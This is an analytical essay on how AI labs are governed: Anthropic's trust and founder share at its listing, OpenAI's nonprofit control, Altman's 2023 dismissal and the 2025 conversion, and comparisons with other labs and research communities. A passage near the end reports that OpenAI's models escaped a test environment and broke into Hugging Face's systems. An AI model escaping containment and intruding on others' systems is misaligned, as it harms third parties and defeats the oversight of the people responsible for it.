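In 2023, people familiar with existential risk research or effective altruism would have recognised most of these names. By 2026, only Shah remained from the original group. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had helped lead the state's working group on advanced AI models before he joined (Anthropic, 2026). Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic said when announcing his appointment that he would bring expertise on how AI is changing the economy.

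The registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have. Since Christiano left in 2024, no trustee has been known mainly for AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though the lack of safety researchers is not obviously a fault. The trustees' main job is choosing directors and judging whether they can stand up to a chief executive. A former central banker may do that better than an AI safety researcher, but may also be slower to see that a technical problem is serious.

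The trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time, but they can still have other ties to the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may have been entirely independent while he served, but a rule against owning shares does not address the prospect of a well-paid job. Stubbs had a weaker tie to Anthropic. As Harvard's AI adviser, he helped obtain access to its model Claude for staff and students, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). New trustees are also chosen "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some say in who oversees it.

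### The founders' share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its registration statement, which set out a large change in who controls the company. The trust would still elect a majority of directors. But the Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, would receive a single share of new Class F stock with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose.

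| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

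The founders needed special stock because they owned too little ordinary stock. Lichtenberg reports that each held about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion among the seven. His other figures imply that the company had roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders owned about a tenth of it. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and a founder can give away almost all of their other shares without losing a say in how the Class F share is voted. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%.

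Ben Mann, who also left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, is not a member of the Founder LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) points out that a footnote in the company's registration statement mentions that people often call him a co-founder. The members are the two Amodeis, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Each can name successors in a confidential, ranked list, so the public may not know who would inherit part of the founders' power.

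The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general votes, and the trust would keep its board majority, which has no expiry date.

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. By the time the offering closed the next day, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The division of power stayed as the company had proposed in October. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), a review of the prospectus written a week after the listing, reports that the trust has four of the seven board seats, while the founders have the other three and 50.1% of the votes. It also repeats the rule about three remaining founders. It puts the share of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is to make charitable donations, at 6.5% of all stock, up from about 5% in Lichtenberg's account,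 but the fund has no vote.

The founders have more control over board seats, and outside investors have less, than on the board that loops described in early October. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders elected the Amodeis. The founders' share now determines who fills all three seats.

### Two disputes

The founders control shareholder votes and the trust controls most board seats, so who wins a dispute between them depends on whether shareholders or the board must decide. Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in billions of dollars. The founders want to release it, but the trustees think it could help someone build a weapon.

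The trustees cannot forbid the release. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the registration statement denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and try to persuade the four directors they elected. If all four agree, the board can vote four to three to hold the model back. The founders' 50.1% does not count here, because each director has one vote and shareholders do not vote on releases. If the chief executive ignored the decision, the board could dismiss him.

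The trust's side therefore wins only if all of its directors vote together. If one sides with the founders, the founders win four to three, and the trustees would have to replace that director while the company prepared the launch. If a seat is empty, the vote could be tied. Under the rules that loops described before the listing, Amodei himself would have decided a tied vote.

If a larger technology company offered to buy Anthropic at twice its share price, the board and then the shareholders would have to approve the merger under Delaware law.

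| Directors elected by the trust | Founders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | The sale goes ahead, even if every other shareholder objects |
| In favour | Against | It fails in the shareholder vote |
| Against | In favour | It fails on the board |
| In favour | No majority view | The other shareholders decide |

The last row covers the case where most of the founders cannot agree. Under the rules, their share then votes in the same proportions as Class A. If 60% of Class A votes were in favour, the Class A holders would contribute 29.94 percentage points (60% of 49.9) and the founders' share 30.06 (60% of 50.1), for a total of 60%. Ordinary shareholders would therefore decide the result, which the founders normally control.

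The trust and the founders can each block a sale, but neither can force one. This is a stronger position than DeepMind's founders ever got from Google. Public investors have a much weaker position, and Anthropic warned them that they generally cannot change the outcome of any vote.

### Overruling the trust

Mowshowitz identifies a third kind of dispute, in which the founders try to change the rules. He concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters, presumably helps them do so.

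If he is right, the listing changed who has the power to disable the trust. In 2023 a supermajority of stockholders held that power and might have used it to get rid of trustees who cost them money. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaving it with the public, because a fund could buy shares for that purpose. The new arrangement protects the trust from public investors but leaves it vulnerable to the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

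Employees might resist a founder who wanted to abandon the company's mission, since many joined because of it. They would be less useful as a check if the trustees tried to remove a popular chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's staff rebelled when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees also own shares that might be worth less if the company moved more slowly. They are likely to side with the founders in the cases where an outside check is most needed.

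The company defends the design by arguing that someone has to be able to put safety before profit, and that ordinary shareholders cannot be relied on to do so. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' stock was meant to help insulate them from outside pressure. Vonk summarises a letter included with the prospectus, in which the founders reserve the right to move more slowly than they could if safety requires it, even if this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. As an example, they cite a model they held back from wide release because it was too good at hacking.

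Delaying a product costs money, so that example is some evidence of the founders' restraint, but the trust exists for the occasions when they don't restrain themselves. No public record shows the trustees or their directors stopping anything the founders wanted. This could mean that the two sides have agreed so far, that they settle their differences privately, or that the trustees are too deferential.

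In the registration statement, Anthropic also uses the vocabulary of the academic debate, warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the sense that Bostrom gave the term about 25 years earlier. A lawyer could have included the phrase simply to protect the company from lawsuits. The statement also reflects the competitive pressure that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Bostrom treated this feedback loop as the point at which one project might leave all the others behind.

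## What happened to OpenAI's nonprofit control

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's trust would prevail in an open dispute with the company's founders. OpenAI's nonprofit board entered such a dispute with its chief executive, Sam Altman, when it dismissed him in November 2023, and it lost within five days. Two years later, OpenAI removed its limit on investors' profits and reduced the nonprofit's powers. If the founders' early commitments were more than rhetoric, they should have made some difference to both the dispute and the later changes.

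### The 2019 structure

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it knew of no legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose first duty was to advance the aims of the 2018 Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. The paperwork began with this warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization"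 to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

These terms are better evidence that the academic debate influenced OpenAI's design than anything in the Charter, because investors had to sign them. Venture capitalists do not normally agree to let a company give up its profits to prevent a race. But a nonprofit has no owners who can replace its directors, so the arrangement depended heavily on who was on the board.

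### How the profit cap worked

Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion. If it generated $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million.

Later investors had different profit caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". The table again uses a $10 million investment and compares the first-round cap with a hypothetical later cap of five times that amount.

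| The investment generates | Investor keeps (cap of 100) | Nonprofit gets | Investor keeps (cap of 5) | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | Nothing | $40 million | Nothing |
| $900 million | $900 million | Nothing | $50 million | $850 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $50 million | $1.45 billion |

A cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits an ordinary investor, since very few investments ever return that much. It matters mainly if a company becomes valuable on a scale that no company has reached, which is the case Bostrom had in mind when he proposed a profit ceiling. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. The founders may have believed this and planned for it, and they may also have picked a number so high that investors would not mind it.

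### The directors who dismissed Altman

Eight people sat on the nonprofit's board in March 2019, including Reid Hoffman and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. By November 2023 both had left, as had Shivon Zilis and former congressman Will Hurd, who had joined later. That left six directors: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

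Sutskever seems to have started the effort to dismiss Altman, although many people at the time saw it as a coup by effective altruists. Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes and needed four, so they could not act without D'Angelo and Sutskever. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered Musk's lawsuit for The Verge, report Toner's testimony that the effort began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government. He had questioned Altman's motives as early as 2017, in the "Honest Thoughts" email.

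On 17 November the board gave a single reason for removing Altman. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The directors gave no examples.

Toner testified under oath in 2026 that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified about lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had believed the nonprofit could resist pressure from investors, but only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

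It is less clear whether the directors acted out of concern for safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Yet TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

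The committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to the board that took over after Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary, which are reasons for some caution about the finding. The former directors also had reason to describe a badly executed decision as a principled one. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because part-time directors cannot check a model themselves. If they stop believing what the chief executive tells them about it, they lose their means of overseeing safety, even if they have no specific complaint about a product.

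The dismissal can therefore be explained without existential-risk research. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that any nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Academic ideas may have affected how high the directors thought the stakes were. McCauley recalled growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

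### Toner's paper on costly signals

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, an academic paper by Toner and two colleagues that caused trouble on OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It proposes "costly signals", which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to keep its word. A company can bind itself by publicly promising to test its models, since breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It can also spend money at the start, commit to later costs, or make investments that it can partly recover over time.

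Toner and her co-authors applied this to OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought researchers had received the long account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published with the model well, but that it had done little to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had reacted to ChatGPT by speeding up or getting around their own safety and ethics reviews. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors considered this delay a more credible signal because it cost Anthropic revenue.

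This is close to the argument of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. An outside scholar could have published the paper with little controversy, but Toner was one of OpenAI's six board members. That November, the New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised a rival. He reportedly thought it could harm the company while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic work. In 2024 she said that he had then misled other directors to try to get her off the board.

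The paper appeared eight years after OpenAI was founded, so it could not have influenced the founders' motives. It probably did not cause Altman's dismissal either, since Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour led to it, not any single act. The dispute shows how awkward it was to put a policy researcher on the board. Toner's job at Georgetown was to assess AI companies in public, and Altman expected directors not to criticise his company. The head of DeepMind's health panel had argued that freedom to speak made the panel's members more powerful than ordinary directors. Toner had that freedom as well as a board vote, but by her account she nearly lost her seat over the paper.

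### Why the staff and investors prevailed

The law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they removed Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to do so. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision just before it was announced.

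Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return, and the directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. In a letter the same day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed the letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

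The nonprofit still had full legal control of the company. But if 97% of the staff had left, it would have controlled some code, a well-known name and a contract for computing power with Microsoft, which had just hired Altman and Brockman. Staff could threaten to leave with little risk because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. Others may have acted out of loyalty, or because the board had told them so little. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup."

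All these employees had presumably signed the agreement with the purple box, which required them to accept that the mission came before their shares. They were still free to quit if they didn't trust the people they worked for.

Over that weekend, the directors also approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a deal that could have led to a merger, but he refused. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would consider merging with a more cautious rival to avoid a race, and this is the closest it is known to have come to doing so. There is no sign that the directors had that statement in mind, and they may simply have needed someone to run the company.

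The New York Times also reported that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. An ordinary company director could hardly say this, but it follows quite directly from the Charter, under which OpenAI's duty is to humanity and the company is only a means of fulfilling it. If the report is accurate, at least one director took the founding documents literally during the crisis. Toner and her colleagues nevertheless gave way on 21 November, four days after the dismissal.

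Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed, joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat, and the board added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony executive and the head of the delivery company Instacart. None of the three was known for work on AI risk. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She left after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI.

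According to California Insider, Altman testified in 2026 that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". That is a fair description, but Altman benefited from the outcome, and one crisis cannot show that a nonprofit board will always lose. WilmerHale found that the directors acted hastily, without a full inquiry or notice to key stakeholders, and did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. They might have won if they had gathered their evidence, warned Microsoft and explained themselves to staff. The crisis also did not test whether employees would rebel against a board that was stopping a dangerous release, because nobody had told them that this was the issue.

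### The conversion of October 2025

The next threat to the nonprofit's control was OpenAI's own proposal, in December 2024, to turn its for-profit company into an ordinary public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan, the nonprofit would become a separate charity whose philanthropic work had no explicit connection to AI safety.

This time two state attorneys general stood in the way. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, this meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in the state. In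 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control by the time its lawyers replied in May. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Jennings's office attributes the change of plan to the two attorneys general.

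OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* valued that stake at $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The table compares the new arrangement with the one OpenAI announced in 2019.

| | 2019 | Since October 2025 |
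|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | The foundation appoints and can remove the directors, through special Class N shares |
| Duty to the mission | It comes before profit in every decision | Directors may consider nothing else on safety and security; elsewhere they balance it with other interests |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| The nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the stock |
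| Directors' independence | Only a minority may hold a financial stake | Within a year, at least two foundation directors must stay off the company's board |

The attorneys general obtained most of what is in the right-hand column apart from the unlimited returns. They also kept the Safety and Security Committee under the foundation. The committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in the foundation's voting rights.

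Under these rules, a director may consider shareholders' profits when voting on an office lease, but not when voting on whether to release a model that is good at hacking. Many decisions, such as how fast to train the next model, fall between these two cases, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides which rule applies. The foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, and nearly all the board's members are directors of the company too.

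### The end of the cap

Whether the nonprofit lost by exchanging the cap for stock depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total value the company ever pays out, and C the sum of all the caps it had promised. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would get V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. With 26% of the stock it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74 ≈ 1.35C

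The total of the caps is not public. If it was $1 trillion, and the foundation's percentage never changed, the nonprofit would receive:

| Total value paid out | Under the caps | With 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes an extremely successful company of a familiar kind, and much worse off if AGI transforms the economy. The cap was meant for the second case. OpenAI gave up the part of its structure that most resembled Bostrom's proposal, and did so when AGI seemed much closer than it had in 2019. Fortune (2025) reports that under the agreement signed with Microsoft at the time, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until someone verifies that AGI exists or until 2030, whichever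 comes first.

Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that their version of events was true. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the foundation's stake was by then worth about $200 billion. When the lawyer asked what part of its mission the foundation could not afford, Schizer said it could have had more.

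Unlike the cap, the Charter, which OpenAI wrote in 2018 as a statement of principles, now appears in agreements with two states. California required the new corporation to publish it, and Delaware required the corporation to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. OpenAI still has a great deal of discretion under these terms, and its new principles of April 2026 omit the stop-and-assist promise.

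### Empty words or weak powers

Ideas about AI risk may have affected only OpenAI's wording. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. The loss of the profit cap and how quickly the board gave in both support his view.

But he overstates the case. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the industry's most prominent chief executive, which they could do only because the founders had given them the power. The profit cap also seems to have constrained OpenAI, since the company spent more than a year negotiating its removal and accepted conditions from two states in return. The 2019 structure was a costly signal by the definition in Toner's paper, although OpenAI gave up less to leave it than its early supporters probably expected.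 The better reading is that the founders gave the nonprofit real powers, but those powers were too weak once the company depended on Microsoft's money and on staff who could leave together.

The nonprofit kept its control in 2025 mainly because of charity law. Altman and Musk had registered OpenAI as a charity in 2015, and a charity cannot give its assets to investors. The debate about AI risk also influenced what the attorneys general chose to protect. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation did not mention safety, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described its mission as including "safe development" and made safety the one subject on which directors must ignore profit. It would have been hard for her to do this if OpenAI had not been promising since 2015 to be safe.

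Some evidence suggests that the foundation uses its remaining powers. Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes this testimony in a review of how well OpenAI has kept its agreements, is otherwise fairly critical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June but advised that stopping them "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Kolter's committee had heard about these warning signs.

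The committee consists of part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". In September 2026 Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027, and had not yet confirmed that the foundation would keep the power to choose its directors afterwards.

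## Other labs, and studies of the research communities

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who knew the research on existential risk, and all three tried unusual governance, but three companies are too few to show that the research led to the governance. Fairness and accountability researchers also set up organisations in these years, and other entrepreneurs started AI companies with weaker ties to academics of any kind. If ideas about AI risk made a difference, both groups should have made different choices from the founders of those three labs.

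### Institutes that grew out of fairness research

The AI Now Institute began as a symposium in 2016. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, chaired it with the Obama White House, as they recalled in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium*. New York University launched their institute on 15 November 2017 to study the effects of biased data and how AI affects civil rights, labour and safety. In NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford says that AI was starting to influence whether people could buy insurance, get through an airport undisturbed or leave jail.

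The founders of the AI Now Institute worked at two of the companies whose technology they were examining. The institute has since moved away from such ties and takes no money from companies. It has operated independently since mid-2022 and is funded by foundation grants. According to InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative think tank, the institute's funders in June 2024 included the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and two organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar. Altman had once wanted Omidyar to be one of five people deciding how OpenAI's technology should be used. The institute is a tax-exempt charity, as OpenAI was in its early years, but it never had to find investors because it needed no supercomputers.

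Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who sat on AI Now's first advisory board, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026. The appointment came five years after Anthropic's founding, and his career as a judge and policy adviser would explain it just as well as his AI Now role.

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She wanted to do AI research where no technology company could block publication, and started the institute with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. The institute is "distributed" because its researchers can stay in their own communities instead of moving to Silicon Valley.

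Gebru left Google in the same month that OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure. Both knew large language models well and had disagreed with their employers about them. Amodei's group thought it had to build larger models to study them properly, and in 2021 it raised $124 million, more than thirty times what DAIR started with. Gebru and her co-authors had argued that existing models already used too much energy and absorbed prejudice from their training text, so it would have made little sense for her to start a company that built bigger ones.

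### What fairness researchers contributed to companies

Companies set up their own ethics bodies in the same period. In September 2016 DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, with DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman as one of its first two chairs. By 2020 it had more than 90 companies and nonprofits as members, according to *Activism by the AI Community*. It took up several of the fairness researchers' concerns. In 2019, for example, it published a critical report on software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Half of its board seats went to people from outside the companies. But it could only make recommendations, and the digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' behaviour.

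DeepMind opened a research unit called DeepMind Ethics and Society in October 2017. Its themes included fairness and managing AI risk, and Nick Bostrom was one of its outside advisers, so it drew on both traditions. DeepMind was seven years old by then, and the unit had no formal power over what the company built.

Researchers at DeepMind also contributed to the scholarship, so some fairness research took place inside the companies. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted papers on AI ethics into six kinds of risk, such as discrimination and misinformation, using definitions from Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind.

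Fairness researchers had their clearest effect on how companies describe their models. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-3 in 2020 and wrote that their paper had inspired the card. This example passes the tests of access, credit and specific match, unlike nearly every claim about the labs' boards or charters. Anthropic also published a model card for Claude. The companies later expanded these documents, often called "system cards", to include tests for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. Much of the newer content came from research on catastrophic risk.

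### Why this tradition produced no frontier developer

Timing only partly explains why AI safety researchers had closer ties to the new companies than fairness researchers did, since fairness researchers had seven years to start a company before Anthropic began. Fairness was also the larger field. More than 450 people were expected at its 2018 conference, while 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that only a few dozen people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, though conference attendance and full-time staff are different measures.

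Money mattered more as models grew. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on how safety researchers built institutions outside academia, points out that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could have afforded to train a language model. Training one took only a handful of graphics processors. AI Now opened with the support of six of its university's schools the year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so for a short time cost was not the main obstacle. By the time Gebru founded DAIR, her $3.7 million might not have paid for a single training run of GPT-3.

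The main reason seems to be that most of these researchers did not want to build such a system. Hendrix interviewed several of them for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Jenna Burrell, a social scientist with a computer science degree, thought a tool that only diagnoses a disease is much easier to understand and control than one meant to solve every problem. She didn't want to offer a rival grand vision of the future: "We're not playing that game."

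Jacob Metcalf, her co-editor on a collection of papers about AI and power, said that researchers can find out what a neighbourhood or a group of patients needs by working closely with them, but that these methods are slow and local. A company building AGI, by contrast, promises something that works for everybody, and it would have trouble releasing a worldwide product if it took this kind of consultation seriously. Metcalf also expected the kind of practical work he favoured to attract less money. He was probably right, since an investor can imagine enormous profits from AGI but not from a fairer way of allocating housing.

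Someone who fears that a careless company will build superintelligence can decide to found a lab and build it first. But people who think the harm comes from a few companies having too much power would see founding another powerful company as making the problem worse.

BLOOM, a 2022 language model about the size of GPT-3, is the nearest thing to an exception. More than a thousand volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built it on a French public supercomputer. They also wrote an ethical charter for the project and a licence that forbade certain harmful uses. People with these concerns could evidently build a very large model when a government supplied the hardware, but their project was temporary and they did not try to keep up with OpenAI.

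### Developers with other motives

The table sets four later companies beside the three main labs. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI.

| Company | Stated aim | Legal form | Founders' known link to AI-risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Solve intelligence | Ordinary British company; later sought outside oversight | Strong |
| OpenAI (2015) | Benefit humanity as a whole | Nonprofit | Strong |
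| Anthropic (2021) | Research on safer AI | Public benefit corporation; a trust since 2023 | Strong |
| xAI (2023) | Understand the universe | Nevada benefit corporation until 2024 | Strong, through Musk |
| Mistral (2023) | Open models and a European alternative | Ordinary French company | Weak |
| DeepSeek (2023) | AGI, pursued out of curiosity | Ordinary Chinese company | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Build safe superintelligence before any other product | Ordinary American company | Strong |

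Mistral is the most useful comparison. Arthur Mensch, one of its three founders, had worked at DeepMind, where he had every chance to hear about existential risk. He has publicly compared talk of AGI to religion. Since 2019, French law has let a company write a social purpose into its statutes and appoint a committee to monitor its progress toward that purpose. Mistral's founders could therefore have adopted a legal form like Anthropic's, but they set up an ordinary company.

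DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund, which paid for the research. He wanted to build AGI, as the founders of the three main labs did, but is not known to have credited anyone who wrote about its dangers. He could have taken the goal from OpenAI, which had made it famous by 2023. China has no close equivalent of a public benefit corporation, so his choice of legal form is weaker evidence about the debate's influence than Mensch's.

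xAI supports the pattern at first sight, but it isn't an independent case, because Musk had also co-founded OpenAI. He argued in 2023 that an AI trying to understand the universe would find people interesting and so would want to keep them around. This is an answer to Bostrom's problem of machines with indifferent goals, though not one that many safety researchers found convincing. That July, the company named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI two months earlier. Musk had registered the company as a benefit corporation in March, and Hendrycks's position gave him advice to offer but no vote. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up its benefit status by May 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI that February for abandoning its mission.

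Safe Superintelligence does not fit the pattern. Sutskever had used the vocabulary of existential risk in private since at least 2017 and had helped dismiss Altman in 2023, but he then set up the company as a for-profit and announced no trust or other unusual oversight. He may have concluded that such structures do not work after seeing a nonprofit board lose to staff and investors.

Four of the seven companies tried or sought unusual governance, and neither Mistral nor DeepSeek was among them. A random choice of four would leave out both companies one time in seven (3/21). This is weak support for a link between founders' ideas and their companies' governance, and it is weaker still because the seven are not a random sample.

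### Who writes papers with whom

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publication records, cover many more people. The largest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They called authors "pure" if all their papers matched keywords from only one field, and "mixed" otherwise. After dropping authors with only one paper, they were left with 4,564, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

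The figure says less than it seems to, because 51% of those authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' with their own colleagues. For every link between the fields, those percentages imply:

- 0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety
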